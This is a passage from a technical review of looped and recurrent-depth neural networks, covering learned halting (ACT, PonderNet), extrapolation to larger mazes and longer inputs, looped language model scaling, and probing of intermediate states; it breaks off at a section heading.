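The argument for addition is similar. The numbers have up to five digits and the running total up to six, so a procedure that handles one column per update would need at least five updates for the longest numbers. The fixed network uses only three, so it must handle several columns together. This doesn't prove that Graves's most efficient networks did the same. Fojo and colleagues' own ACT networks averaged five to seven updates per number when they succeeded, which could allow a digit-by-digit method. But since the task can be solved without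 such a method, solving it is no evidence that a network uses one, and a slope of one step per digit would need to be backed by evidence from inside the network. The case against a scan is stronger for parity, because even Fojo and colleagues' successful ACT networks averaged only about two updates.

Fojo and colleagues leave open why the repeats help but suggest two reasons. Repeating the update may let the network gradually refine its estimate of the same features, as some researchers think the layers of residual networks do. Or the repeats may simply apply more non-linear operations, so that the same number of weights can represent more complicated functions. The second explanation is almost exactly the added-capacity reading, and neither involves representing future states. With too many repeats, training became unstable, and accuracy on parity rose at first but fell late in training.

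### PonderNet on longer inputs

Banino and colleagues report that PonderNet was more accurate than ACT on the parity task and used fewer steps. ACT solved the task at only a few values of $\tau$, and its results varied widely between runs. PonderNet failed only with a prior of 0.9, which corresponds to an average of about 1.1 steps. With a prior that favoured ten steps, it still settled at roughly three, so it also solves 64-bit parity in far too few steps to be reading the bits one at a time.

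The more interesting test of PonderNet used vectors with 96 positions. Between 1 and 48 of the positions held a 1 or −1 in training, and between 49 and 96 did in testing. PonderNet was almost perfect on the test vectors, taking about five steps, while ACT performed at chance.

The network has separate input weights for each position, and it could not have learned useful weights for a position that always held 0. The filled positions in training must therefore have been spread over the whole vector, so the test vectors have more filled positions but none that were always empty in training. The test is still hard. If about half of the filled positions hold 1s, a training vector rarely has more than about 30 of them, while the fullest test vectors have about 48. A network that relied on a separate counting unit for each total would have had almost no training on the higher totals, so PonderNet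 seems to have learned something more reusable.

Banino and colleagues see the rise from three steps to five as a sign that the network adapts its computation to the difficulty of the problem. But the three-step figure comes from networks trained on the 64-position task, so they are comparing two separately trained groups. They also did not test a network with five fixed steps. Learning to give usable answers at several steps may have helped PonderNet as much as stopping at the right one.

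The paper's other two tasks involve combining facts. bAbI has 20 kinds of simple questions about short stories. A transformer with PonderNet solved all 20 with an average error of 0.15%, compared with 0.29% for the Universal Transformer, which uses ACT. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but PonderNet needed 1,658 steps to solve the tasks and the Universal Transformer 10,161. In the other task, the network is shown pairs of images, A with B and B with C, and has to infer that A goes with C. PonderNet got 97.9% of these right and the Universal Transformer 85.6%, although the two did about equally well on pairs they had been shown directly. This suggests PonderNet was better at linking two facts, which could take two steps in sequence, but again there was no control with a fixed number of steps.

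### When learned halting fails

More recent work has tested learned halting on tasks where researchers know roughly how many steps a network needs. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) used graph reachability, in which the model is given a set of points joined by one-way links and must decide whether a path leads from one given point to another. Chen restricted attention so that information can cross only one link per pass. A path of eight links, or hops, therefore needs at least eight passes.

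Chen trained a Universal Transformer with ACT on paths of one to five hops. It still solved 6-hop problems almost perfectly, but its accuracy on problems with 8 or more hops was exactly 50%, which is chance. The average number of steps at the start and end points rose only from about 3 on 1-hop problems to about 4.5 on problems with 8 to 12 hops. Looping itself did not cause the failure, because a looped transformer that Chen ran for a set number of passes solved 8-hop problems. The ACT model appears to have learned how long to run for the paths in its training data, and the penalty did nothing to prepare it for longer ones.

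These counts are only a rough guide to how far information travels, because points that are still running can keep passing it on after others have halted. That is presumably how the model solved 6-hop problems with about 4.3 steps at the two ends. Chen found a much closer match on nested logical expressions. On those 10 to 14 levels deep, the model took about 10.2 steps, roughly the number Chen estimated it needed, and got 91% right.

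In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) found that PonderNet-style training on binary addition often put almost all the halting probability on one loop, despite a loss term meant to prevent this. They suspect that a small early preference for one loop reinforces itself, because the halting probabilities also weight the training. They trained looped transformers on numbers with fewer than 20 digits, tested them on 20 to 60 digits, and scored each model at whichever loop gave the best answer, so a badly chosen stop could not lower the score. PonderNet-style training reached 29.4%, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points between runs, compared with 34.2% and 7.4 points for a fixed 20 loops.

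Kuo and colleagues' own method, RL-Halting, draws one stopping point at random from learned probabilities, trains the model only on the answer at that point, and makes stopping points with a low loss more likely. It reached 45.0% with a standard deviation of only 2.7 points, and it tended to stop at later loops as the numbers got longer. But when the model had to choose its own stopping point, it got only 39.2% of the longer sums right. Using more loops on longer numbers therefore does not guarantee that the loops carry out a correct addition procedure. On a task that only required copying the input, RL-Halting's results varied very little between runs but were consistently worse than those of the fixed schedules when each model was scored at its best loop.

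Language models show similar problems. In their work on *RecurTrace*, Wang and colleagues added ACT and PonderNet halting to a looped language model and kept its other weights fixed. Both methods stopped after one loop in all six settings, because few examples benefited from more loops and the pressure to stop early dominated. They caution that this isn't a fair test of either method, since both were designed to train together with the whole network. Wu and colleagues did train whole models. When they let a model trained with the mixture loss stop at random, as PonderNet does, its predictions got worse by about 0.2 bits per byte of text. A model trained to always run three loops was only 0.02 bits per byte worse than one at full depth. As with Fojo and colleagues' control, a fixed number of steps did better than a learned one.

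In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu and colleagues wanted to separate a halting unit's effect on stopping from its effect on training. They trained some models without a halting unit, using fixed weights on the loops. After training, they stopped these models with a simple rule, such as stopping once the gap between the scores of the two leading answers was large enough.

The main task was arithmetic with remainders, using expressions of up to ten operations. The models could run up to six loops. Fixed-weight models with the simple rule reached 99% accuracy with about 1.5 loops on average. Models with a learned halting unit needed 2.8 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98% under the same prior. The learned units did stop later on harder expressions, but the models' answers at those loops weren't good enough for this to help.

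Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained models and fitted new halting units to them. The new units worked well on the fixed-weight models but did no better than the old ones on the models that had been trained with a halting unit. The halting unit itself was therefore capable enough, and the damage came mainly from its effect on training.

The advantage of simple rules is less clear in the Ouro language models. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the best simple rule was more accurate than Ouro's exit gate in five, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Many of the differences are small and come from single runs. Pagadala notes that Ouro's developers found that their gate performed best at every budget on one of these benchmarks, though a rule based on how much the state had changed came within one or two points of it.

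### What step counts can show

Popescu and colleagues' results with simple stopping rules suggest a mundane explanation for rising step counts. Their fixed-weight models never learned when to stop, but their answers to harder expressions stayed uncertain for more loops, so any rule that stops only once the model is confident will take longer on them. This would happen if the network ran an algorithm with more steps for harder problems, but also if it gradually improved a guess that started out worse on those problems. The expressions had up to ten operations, and the models typically needed only one or two loops, so the loops can't each correspond to a single operation.

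A small step count is often more informative than one that rises with difficulty. If a network solves a problem in two steps, it isn't using any procedure that needs more than two in sequence. A large count doesn't show that the network is using a long procedure, since some of the steps may do nothing useful.

Sudoku is a good test for something closer to lookahead, because a common way to solve a hard puzzle is to try a number, follow its consequences and go back if they lead to a contradiction. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) compares the stopping times of two looped networks on about 42,000 Sudoku puzzles with two measures of difficulty, the number of blank cells and the number of times a conventional solver had to backtrack. The networks tended to run longer on harder puzzles, but the relation was weak. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if harder puzzles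 always took longer, was about 0.36 for one network and 0.20 for the other, and it was almost the same for blank cells as for backtracks. If the networks searched as the solver does, their stopping times would probably follow the backtracks more closely, so they may search differently or not search at all.

Step counts are most convincing as evidence when the required number is known in advance and running too long also breaks the answer. *PAR* (2026) reports such a case, in which a looped network tracks how a sequence of swaps rearranges five items. The method, progress-aligned recurrence, trains the network to move through the sequence as it loops. After training on at most 32 swaps, the network got 93.2% of 512-swap sequences right when it ran for exactly 512 loops. A few extra loops brought its accuracy close to zero. With a learned stopping rule and no information about the length, it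 still reached 92.9%, although results varied a lot between the six runs. This is strong evidence for an iterative algorithm with a definite end. However, the network is given every swap, so it doesn't have to compare options or look ahead.

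## Can repeating the same layers solve harder problems than the network was trained on?

The network in *PAR* could run for longer on longer sequences because it has recurrent depth, and so repeats one block of layers:

$$h_0 = p(x), \qquad h_t = f(h_{t-1}) \ \text{ for } t = 1,\dots,T, \qquad y = g(h_T)$$

Here $f$ is the repeated block, $p$ is a small part that encodes the input $x$, and $g$ is a small part that reads out the answer. Because every loop uses the same weights, one can increase the number of loops $T$ after training. An ordinary 20-layer network can't be extended this way because a 21st layer would have no trained weights.

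If a network does better with 20 loops than with 10 on problems like those in its training data, the extra loops could be helping in almost any way, because training adjusted the weights to use them. A stricter test is to add loops after training and try larger problems. The network was never trained to use the later loops, and memorised solutions to small problems are of little use on large ones. If accuracy still rises, the block must be able to make progress on whatever partial result it receives, as an iterative algorithm does. A simpler explanation is that more loops may just let information travel further across a large input, so the experiments have to control for that.

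### From small problems to larger ones

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, tested this on three tasks with convolutional networks. A convolutional layer computes each position's new values from the old values at that position and its neighbours. It uses the same weights everywhere, so the network can run on inputs of any size. Information moves at most one position per layer, and each loop consists of four layers.

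In the first task, prefix sums, the network reads a string of bits and outputs the parity of the bits up to and including each position, so 10110100 becomes 11011000. The networks were trained on 32-bit strings. At a depth of 44 layers (ten loops plus four separate layers), looped networks got 31% of 40-bit strings entirely right, compared with 25% for ordinary networks of the same depth with separate weights in every layer. Sharing weights made only a small difference by itself, but with more loops at test time the looped networks solved over 90% of the longer strings.

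Adding layers did not let ordinary networks catch up. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained ordinary networks with up to 528 layers on the same 32-bit strings, and the best results were 53% on 40 bits and 27% on 44 bits. The distance that information can travel doesn't explain the gap, because 44 layers are enough to carry it from one end of a 40-bit string to the other. Ordinary networks can also represent a solution, since they got over 99% right when trained directly on the longer strings, as the looped networks did. These results are good evidence against the added-capacity reading, because the deepest ordinary networks had more operations and far more weights than the looped networks.

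The networks' outputs after each loop show the first bits settling early and the last bits settling at the end, as in a left-to-right scan. The architecture almost forces this order, because the fifth output bit depends only on nearby inputs, while information from the first input takes at least 39 layers to reach the fortieth output bit. When Schwarzschild and colleagues spaced out the positions that each layer reads, so information could travel faster, networks could fit strings of N bits with fewer than N layers. The procedure a network learns seems to depend on how quickly its layers can move information.

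For the second task, the networks trained on mazes of 9 × 9 cells and then had to mark the route from start to goal in mazes of 13 × 13. An answer counted as correct only if every pixel was right. Networks trained with 20 loops solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 loops and over 70% when run for 25.

### Overthinking

These networks got worse again when they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this overthinking and propose two remedies. The first, which they call recall, gives the block the original input again at every loop:

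$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x)$$

Without it, the network receives the problem only once, and any detail that the state loses along the way is gone for good.

The second remedy, progressive training, is meant to stop the network from learning behaviour tied to a particular loop, such as a step it performs only on loop five. The network first runs for a random number of loops, and training does not backpropagate through these loops. It then has to reach the solution from that state within a random number of further loops, with at most 30 in total. This teaches the block to improve a partial solution at any stage.

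The table gives the percentage of problems each type of network solved at its best number of loops, after training on 32-bit strings or 9 × 9 mazes.

| Network | 48 bits | 512 bits | 13 × 13 maze | 59 × 59 maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, separate layers | 27.2 | 0 | 38.2 | 0 |
| Looped | 94.6 | 0 | 85.6 | 0 |
| Looped, progressive training | 97.7 | 11.3 | 86.1 | 0 |
| Looped, recall | 99.97 | 96.2 | 99.9 | 82.7 |
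| Looped, both | 99.96 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 97.3 |

Recall accounts for most of the improvement. Progressive training helps mainly on large mazes, though it also roughly halves the number of loops needed on 512-bit strings. The averages include only networks that reached 99% accuracy in training, which excludes about one in five of the maze networks with recall.

Bansal and colleagues then ran their maze solver, which had trained with at most 30 loops, for 2,000 loops on 100 mazes of 201 × 201 cells. It solved 74 of them and got a single pixel wrong in 20 others. They also show one solved maze of 801 × 801 cells. The main text gives 20,000 loops for this maze and a caption gives 10,000, but both give a depth of 100,004 layers, which fits 20,000 loops of five layers each.

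Running for so long is safe because the state of a network with recall changes less and less with each loop. It approaches a fixed point, which the block leaves unchanged, so the network needs no halting rule. Penalising long runs even seems to do harm. When Bansal and colleagues changed the loss to do this in preliminary trials, the resulting networks solved 94% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 mazes.

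They also replaced the network's state with zeros after it had solved a 13 × 13 maze, and the network solved the maze again. When they swapped in the state from a different maze, the network still solved the maze in its input, taking about 29 loops on average compared with 22 from a normal start. On prefix sums, they flipped one input bit after the network had finished. The time it took to correct its output grew roughly linearly with that bit's distance from the end of the string. This would be expected if the correction has to travel along the string to the end, and it is stronger evidence for an iterative algorithm than the order in which the bits settle.

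### Does the maze solver look ahead?

Filling in dead ends, which requires no lookahead, is enough to solve these mazes. The program that generates them starts with walls everywhere and removes a wall each time it enters a new cell. The finished maze has no loops, so exactly one route connects any two cells.

Dead-end filling blocks every cell that has only one open neighbour and is neither the start nor the goal, and repeats until nothing changes. A side passage three cells long disappears after three rounds, because blocking its last cell makes the next one a dead end. All side passages shrink at the same time, until only the route is left.

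This would explain why larger mazes take more loops and why extra loops do no harm. But the simplest form of the rule doesn't fit the swapping experiment, because it never reopens a blocked cell. If it started with the cells blocked in another maze, parts of the correct route would stay blocked. The trained networks recovered, so whatever rule they use can also undo mistakes.

Another possible rule spreads distances from the goal. The goal gets the number 0, and every other cell repeatedly takes the lowest number among its open neighbours and adds one. Each number eventually equals the number of moves from that cell to the goal, and following decreasing numbers from the start gives the route. This rule is as local as filling in dead ends, but the information it passes between neighbours brings it much closer to lookahead. The network would be using the consequences of going each way to decide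 which cells belong to the route.

The intermediate outputs do not show which rule the networks use. In one example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the network marks two routes from the start after four loops and only the correct one after seven. It could be comparing two options, or it could be partway through removing a side passage. Timing would be more informative, because the time needed to fill in dead ends depends on the longest side passage, while the time needed to spread distances grows with the length of the route. Mazes with a short route and long side passages would distinguish the two rules, but neither group ran this test. Mazes with two complete routes could also distinguish them, because filling in dead ends leaves both routes open, while spreading distances favours the shorter one.

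Chess, the third task, is a better test of lookahead because the best move depends on the possible replies. But it gives weaker evidence of transfer to harder problems. The board is always the same size, so "harder" means puzzles that people fail more often, and these need not require more steps. On puzzles slightly harder than those in training, Bansal and colleagues' best networks reached 82.7%, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary deep network. Part of that gap isn't due to the harder puzzles, because the ordinary network already scored lower on new puzzles of the training difficulty (83% versus 94%). On much harder puzzles, both remedies still helped, but accuracy seemed to reach a limit.

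### Looped and ordinary language models

Most researchers studying looped language models have instead asked how they compare with ordinary models that do the same amount of computation. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared a transformer of $k$ layers looped $L$ times with two ordinary transformers. One had $k$ layers, so it had the same number of weights. The other had $kL$ layers, so it had the same depth and computation but $L$ times as many weights.

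On small artificial tasks, the looped model matched or nearly matched the deep one. A single layer failed completely at adding 32 three-digit numbers. Looped 12 times, it got 99.6% right, compared with 100% for 12 separate layers. On synthetic maths problems, a single layer got 24.5% right, while one layer looped eight times and eight separate layers both got 73.2%.

In another task, the model had to hop back through a string of letters. Each hop finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. With 32 hops, one layer looped six times got 99.5% right, compared with 49% for one layer run once. Six loops are too few for the model to have made one hop per loop. It could have worked out where one hop leads from every position, then combined these into two hops, four, eight and so on, reaching 32 on the sixth loop. Nobody has shown that it does this, but it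 illustrates how an iterative algorithm can need far fewer steps than the procedure that defines the task.

These results separate the effect of more weights from the effect of more operations. The deep model can store more because it has more weights, but this brought almost no benefit on these tasks, so the looped model's advantage over the shallow one must come from the extra operations. It is less clear whether those operations had to happen in sequence, because the looped and deep models have the same serial depth and the comparison does not include a shallow network wide enough to do as many operations. The models also ran with the same number of loops as in training, so the results don't test transfer to harder problems.

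Saunshi and colleagues then trained models with 24 layers of computation on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The table compares a model that loops four layers six times with the two ordinary models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other rows show accuracy in per cent.

| Measure | 4 layers | 4 layers, looped 6 times | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 10.12 | 8.79 | 7.40 |
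| Questions answered from memory | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a given passage | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Maths word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Simple reasoning tasks | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

Looping closed about half the gap with the 24-layer model in perplexity and factual recall, and considerably more of the gap in maths. On the simple reasoning tasks, such as working out the value of *d* from "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b", the looped model beat the 24-layer model, even though its layers had only a sixth as many weights.

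Another experiment suggests that repetition helps for reasons largely unrelated to the amount of computation. Saunshi and colleagues trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that made each group of four layers resemble the next. Its perplexity stayed about the same, but its score rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on maths and from 47.5% to 57.2% on the reasoning tasks. The model does as many operations as one trained without the penalty, so the gain must come from the weights it learned. But a weaker penalty lowered the reasoning score to 42.5%, so the effect may not be very stable.

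### What another loop is worth

Two larger projects have made looped language models better known. One is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues trained on 800 billion tokens. Summarising the work in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) writes that Huginn's reasoning improves with more loops, up to the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model uses. That figure measures computation, and doesn't mean that Huginn performs as well as an ordinary model of that size.

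The other project is Zhu and colleagues' Ouro, whose models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and match ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. The models differ less in computation than in size, because running the layers of a 2.6-billion-parameter model four times takes roughly as much computation per token as running an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model once. Zhu and colleagues also found that looped and ordinary models both store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped ones are better at combining facts.

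Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the trade-off. All their models apply 20 layers to each token. Four of these layers run once. The other 16 are either all separate or consist of eight layers looped twice, four looped four times, or two looped eight times. The models therefore do almost the same computation and differ mainly in how many weights they have. To compare them, Schwethelm and colleagues define an effective number of parameters:

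$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}$$

$N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters that the model uses once per token, $N_{\text{rec}}$ counts those in the looped block, and $r$ is the number of loops. Repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones if $\varphi$ were 1, and would add nothing if $\varphi$ were 0.

Across 116 training runs, the best-fitting exponent was 0.46. A block looped four times is therefore worth $4^{0.46}$, or about 1.9, separate blocks, and one looped eight times is worth about 2.6. By this measure, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but it takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. Looping improves text prediction without adding weights, but using the same computation for separate layers improves it more.

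The exponent also depends on how the model trains. To save computation, developers often let the training signal reach only the last few loops. Schwethelm and colleagues found that this lowers $\varphi$ to 0.38. Giving the model two parallel channels to carry information between loops raises it to 0.65. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) similarly finds that letting the training signal reach more loops improves predictions more than running additional loops does.

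Looping probably cannot replace size indefinitely. *Parcae* (2026) counts every loop as if it added a full set of new parameters, but in two other recent scaling laws, the gain levels off at a finite value however many loops the model runs. These laws come from *Truncate or Not?* and *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026). The second law limits how many effective parameters looping can add. The researchers fitted it to models with up to eight loops and checked it at 16, and they don't claim that the limit holds beyond this range.

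Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on maths problems and simple reasoning tasks, so they could not confirm the reasoning advantage that Saunshi and colleagues reported. This does not refute that result, because even Schwethelm's largest model was trained on less than a fifth as much text as Saunshi's models.

### Too many loops

Bansal and colleagues' maze solvers kept working when run for far more loops than in training, but looped language models usually don't. In *LoopFormer*, Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026) report that these models' internal representations tend to collapse when the models run for fewer or more loops than in training. At each loop, the LoopFormer model receives its progress through the run and the size of the step to take, and it is trained on runs of different lengths. The model can stop early without this collapse,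 but it never runs for longer than its training maximum, so the study does not test transfer to harder problems. With three layers looped eight times, it averaged 44.8% on ten language benchmarks. A plain looped model averaged 42.9% and an ordinary 24-layer model 45.3%, so looping brought no advantage over separate layers here.

*LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence against many loops. The team trained four versions of a seven-billion-parameter programming model on 18 trillion tokens each, with one to four passes through the layers. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the model scored 43.0% with one pass, 64.4% with two, 27.6% with three and 22.4% with four. The paper's advice to "only loop once" therefore means making one extra pass. Average scores over ten benchmarks were 38.0, 46.5, 36.9 and 34.3 for one to four passes.

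Each version ran with the number of passes it had trained with, so this is not overthinking in the earlier sense. Yang and colleagues blame their model's design. To run the passes in parallel, the model starts a token's next pass from the token's original vector plus the previous token's state, rather than directly from the token's own last result as in ordinary looping. In their measurements, the resulting mismatch stays about the same at each pass while the benefit of another pass shrinks, so the harm eventually outweighs the benefit.

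Training may also have contributed. *Loop-μP* (2026) finds that more loops make training less stable and change the best learning rate (how strongly each training example adjusts the weights). Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate for all four versions, which may have put those with more passes at a disadvantage. Their results are a reason for caution about this design and training recipe, but much weaker evidence about ordinary looping.

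### Depth and memory

Sapunov studied how repeating a layer and adding memory can substitute for each other in a very small Universal Transformer that could apply its single layer up to 18 times to hard Sudoku puzzles. He added memory tokens, which are learned vectors that sit beside the puzzle's 81 cells and change on every pass. Without these tokens to hold intermediate results, repeating the layer was of little use, and the network solved at most 5% of the puzzles in any setup he tried. With 8 to 32 tokens, it solved about 57%.

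With a penalty on the number of steps, networks with more memory stopped sooner. The average fell from 11.6 steps with 8 memory tokens to 10.3 with 32, while accuracy stayed about the same. Total computation did not fall, because each step updated more vectors. Updating 89 vectors 11.6 times takes about 1,032 updates, and updating 113 vectors 10.3 times takes about 1,164. The networks seem to have replaced some sequential steps with more parallel computation in each step, which suggests that the extra steps had partly served as working space. Sapunov ran each of these settings only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

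Running one of the networks for more steps than in training also helped. Its accuracy rose from 52% after 18 steps to 66% after 36, then fell slightly to 64% after 64. The weights stayed the same, so the block could evidently keep improving an unfinished solution. But these puzzles were no harder than those in training, so this is weaker evidence of a general procedure than the results on large mazes.

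When Sapunov trained the network on only 1,000 puzzles and variations of them, it learned those almost perfectly but solved just 6 to 8% of new ones. The Tiny Recursive Model, which also repeats its layers, solved 87.4% of new ones after training on the same number of puzzles. Repeating a layer can let a network learn a reusable procedure, but the network may still memorise its training examples.

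## What happens inside a network while its layers repeat?

A looped network that solves new puzzles has learned something reusable, but finding out what each loop contributes requires looking at the network's state between loops. Suppose a network receives a list of one-way links between numbered points and must name the point reached by following four links from point 3. The links lead from 3 to 11, then to 6, 2 and finally 9.

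If every loop carries out a new step, the state should hold 11 after the first loop, then 6, 2 and 9, and longer chains should take more loops. If the loops refine a single answer, early states should already lean towards 9, and later states more strongly. The state may also settle at a fixed point, which further loops leave unchanged. A fixed point fits both patterns, because a finished procedure has no steps left and a good answer needs no more refining. How the state gets there, and whether the answer it settles on is right, are therefore more informative than the fact that it settles.

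Researchers can look for such content with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the current point, from the state. The logit lens applies the network's own output layer to an unfinished state to get the answer the network would produce if it stopped there. In activation patching, researchers copy internal values from one run of a network into another and check whether the output changes.

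The numbers 11, 6 and 2 are intermediate values in a calculation that has only one possible sequence of steps, so finding them in the state would not be evidence of lookahead.

### Following a chain of links

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small transformers on this task, with 16 points joined in a ring and questions of 1 to 15 hops. Their main network loops four layers eight times and has 3.2 million parameters. They compared it with a network of 32 separate layers and 25.7 million parameters. The training loss never scores intermediate points, so it doesn't directly reward the network for representing them.

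On 8-hop questions, probes on the looped network found the successive points in order, at roughly one per loop. The first hop took about two loops, and the network later made two hops in a single loop. Networks with 16 loops of two layers also made about one hop per loop in two of the three runs examined. In those two runs, the answer appeared by loop 12 and no further points appeared in the remaining loops. In the third run, the answer appeared by loop 10, although the probes could never read most of the intermediate points. Networks with four loops of eight layers made several hops per loop. The pace therefore depends on how many loops the network has in training.

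The network with 32 separate layers failed in all five runs at the main learning rate, while the looped network succeeded in all five. At a lower rate, the network with separate layers succeeded in four runs, but it solved the task differently. Its states held no readable point beyond the start for the first 25 layers, and on 4-hop questions the three intermediate points and the answer all appeared between layers 26 and 30. Both networks apply 32 layers, so the gradual progress must come from repeating the same weights and not from depth alone. The success at the lower rate also shows that the task doesn't require gradual progress.

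Sesodia and colleagues then used activation patching on 6-hop questions. They gave the looped network a second prompt with the same links but a different starting point, and copied its state at the answer position into its computation on the original prompt. In two of three runs, copying the state after the second loop was enough to make the network always give the second prompt's answer. In the third run, they had to copy the state after the sixth loop.

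The copied state clearly determines the answer, but it could contain the other starting point or an already finished answer. A harder version of the test uses a second prompt with different links. If the state holds only the current point, the remaining loops should start there and follow the original prompt's links. This happened in only one of five runs with eight loops and in none with 16. The logit lens also followed every hop in only one run for each number of loops. So there is good evidence that the intermediate points appear in order, but much less evidence that each loop simply reads the current point and follows the next link.

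Two related studies suggest that this behaviour is not limited to one task. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli and colleagues, 2026) studied multi-hop questions, which require the network to follow several kinds of relation from fact to fact. Sesodia and colleagues count this study among those that describe a looped model as using one loop per step, though their own four-loop networks don't fit that description. They also mention concurrent work by Zhang and colleagues on combining long sequences of operations, in which looped networks resolve a fixed number of positions per loop, a number again set in training. All these results concern intermediate values.

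### Which loops the training data affect

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) builds on an existing measure of how much one training example helped with one test example. The measure compares the two examples' gradients, the lists of weight changes that would lower the loss on each. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on the first example should have improved the result on the second.

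In a looped network, every loop uses the same weights, so a test example's gradient is a sum with one part for each loop. Kaissis and colleagues keep these parts separate:

$$\mathcal{I}_t(z,z') = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla \ell(w_k; z)\cdot \phi_t(w_k; z')$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ the test example and $\ell$ the loss. The sum runs over saved versions $w_k$ of the weights, with learning rates $\eta_k$, and $\phi_t$ is the part of the test gradient that comes from loop $t$. The result shows at which loops the training example affects how the network processes the test example.

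In the first experiment, a single looped layer trained on parity, with strings of up to 21 bits and one loop per bit, got every 40-bit test string right. On the alternating string 0101…, the influence of the training data rose and fell every four loops. The state at the answer position also repeated every four loops, moving through four clusters in a fixed order.

One would expect four clusters from a left-to-right scan. The running parity of 01010101 is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which repeats every four bits, and the current bit and the parity so far form four different combinations. However, the parity of an alternating string depends only on its length, so a network that merely counted its loops in fours could also get these strings right. Kaissis and colleagues replaced the network's output layer with a table that assigns a parity to each of the four clusters. The table was about 93% accurate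 on the 40-bit test strings, where counting would not help because they all have the same length. The clusters must therefore carry information about the bits, as a running parity would, which makes mere counting unlikely. The decisive test would be to swap the state for one from the opposite cluster halfway through and see whether the answer flips.

When a single layer was trained on Sudoku with an average of 32 loops, extra loops helped more on puzzles with more blank cells. Kaissis and colleagues report that the influence of the training data also lasts for more loops on these puzzles. The difference looks small in their figures, where the second half of the run accounts for about 24 to 25% of the influence on puzzles with 46 or 47 blanks and almost the same share on puzzles with 49 or 50. The measure shows when the training data matter, but not what the network computes at that point.

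### Looped language models

Evidence for separate steps is much weaker in models trained on ordinary text. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for a hidden chain of reasoning in Huginn, the looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. They read its states with the logit lens and the model's own final layers, and found little sign that each loop adds a reasoning step.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu's readings may have missed intermediate points, because the logit lens often missed them in their own small networks, even where trained probes could find them. Lu and colleagues trained no probes. Huginn's training may also discourage a steady pace, since the number of loops changes from one training step to the next and the training signal reaches only the last eight loops. Ordinary text also rarely has a known right answer for each step. Lu's result is therefore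 weak evidence that Huginn has no such steps, but there is no positive evidence that it has them.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of how the states change, without trying to decode intermediate results. The researchers gave 256 maths word problems to four models: Huginn, Ouro (1.4 billion parameters), Parcae (770 million), and a version of Meta's Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model. They treated the state after 128 loops as an approximate fixed point and measured each earlier state's distance from it. In three models the state came close to that point within a few loops, while in Ouro it kept drifting.

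A block of several layers can be at a fixed point even though the state changes from layer to layer. Each layer then produces the same result on every loop, so the state repeats the same cycle. Attention also becomes nearly constant from one loop to the next. A network that follows a chain of links has to attend to a different link at each hop, so once attention stops changing, later loops are no longer retrieving anything new.

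Each loop also resembles a complete run of an ordinary model. Ordinary models tend to mix information between tokens in some layers and sharpen their prediction of the next token in later ones, and most of the looped models repeated this sequence in every loop. The exception was Huginn, whose mixing pattern matched no ordinary model in the comparison. Repeating the whole sequence fits gradual refinement better than a division into different steps. But these measurements only describe how widely attention spreads and how accurate the current prediction is, so the same layers might still do similar work on new content each time.

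Blayney and colleagues traced the stability partly to the design. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama receive the original input again at every loop, as in Bansal and colleagues' recall networks, but Ouro does not. In models of 12 layers with random weights, leaving out the repeated input made every version unstable. For some designs, one can write the update as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + \mathcal{R}(h_t, e)$$

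where $h_t$ is the state, $e$ the repeated input, $A$ and $B$ tables of weights and $\mathcal{R}$ the non-linear part. If one ignores $\mathcal{R}$, two different states move together over time provided that all of $A$'s eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions, are smaller than 1 in size. In the converted Llama, the largest is 0.48. This part of the update would eventually roughly halve any difference with each loop and leave less than 1% of it after eight.

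This may explain a result from Kaissis and colleagues, who converted a chat model with 328 million parameters in a similar way and trained it with four loops on average. On maths problems, the influence of the training data grew almost exponentially towards the end of the run, and the last loop usually accounted for at least half of it, however many loops the model ran. If every loop halves differences in the state, a small change in the last loop has its full effect on the answer, a change one loop earlier has half the effect, and so on. The last loop's share would then be about half for a run of any length. Kaissis and colleagues suspect instead that the model keeps count of its loops, but the halving would produce this pattern without a counter. Accuracy also stopped improving beyond four loops, as expected if the state had settled by then.

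### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

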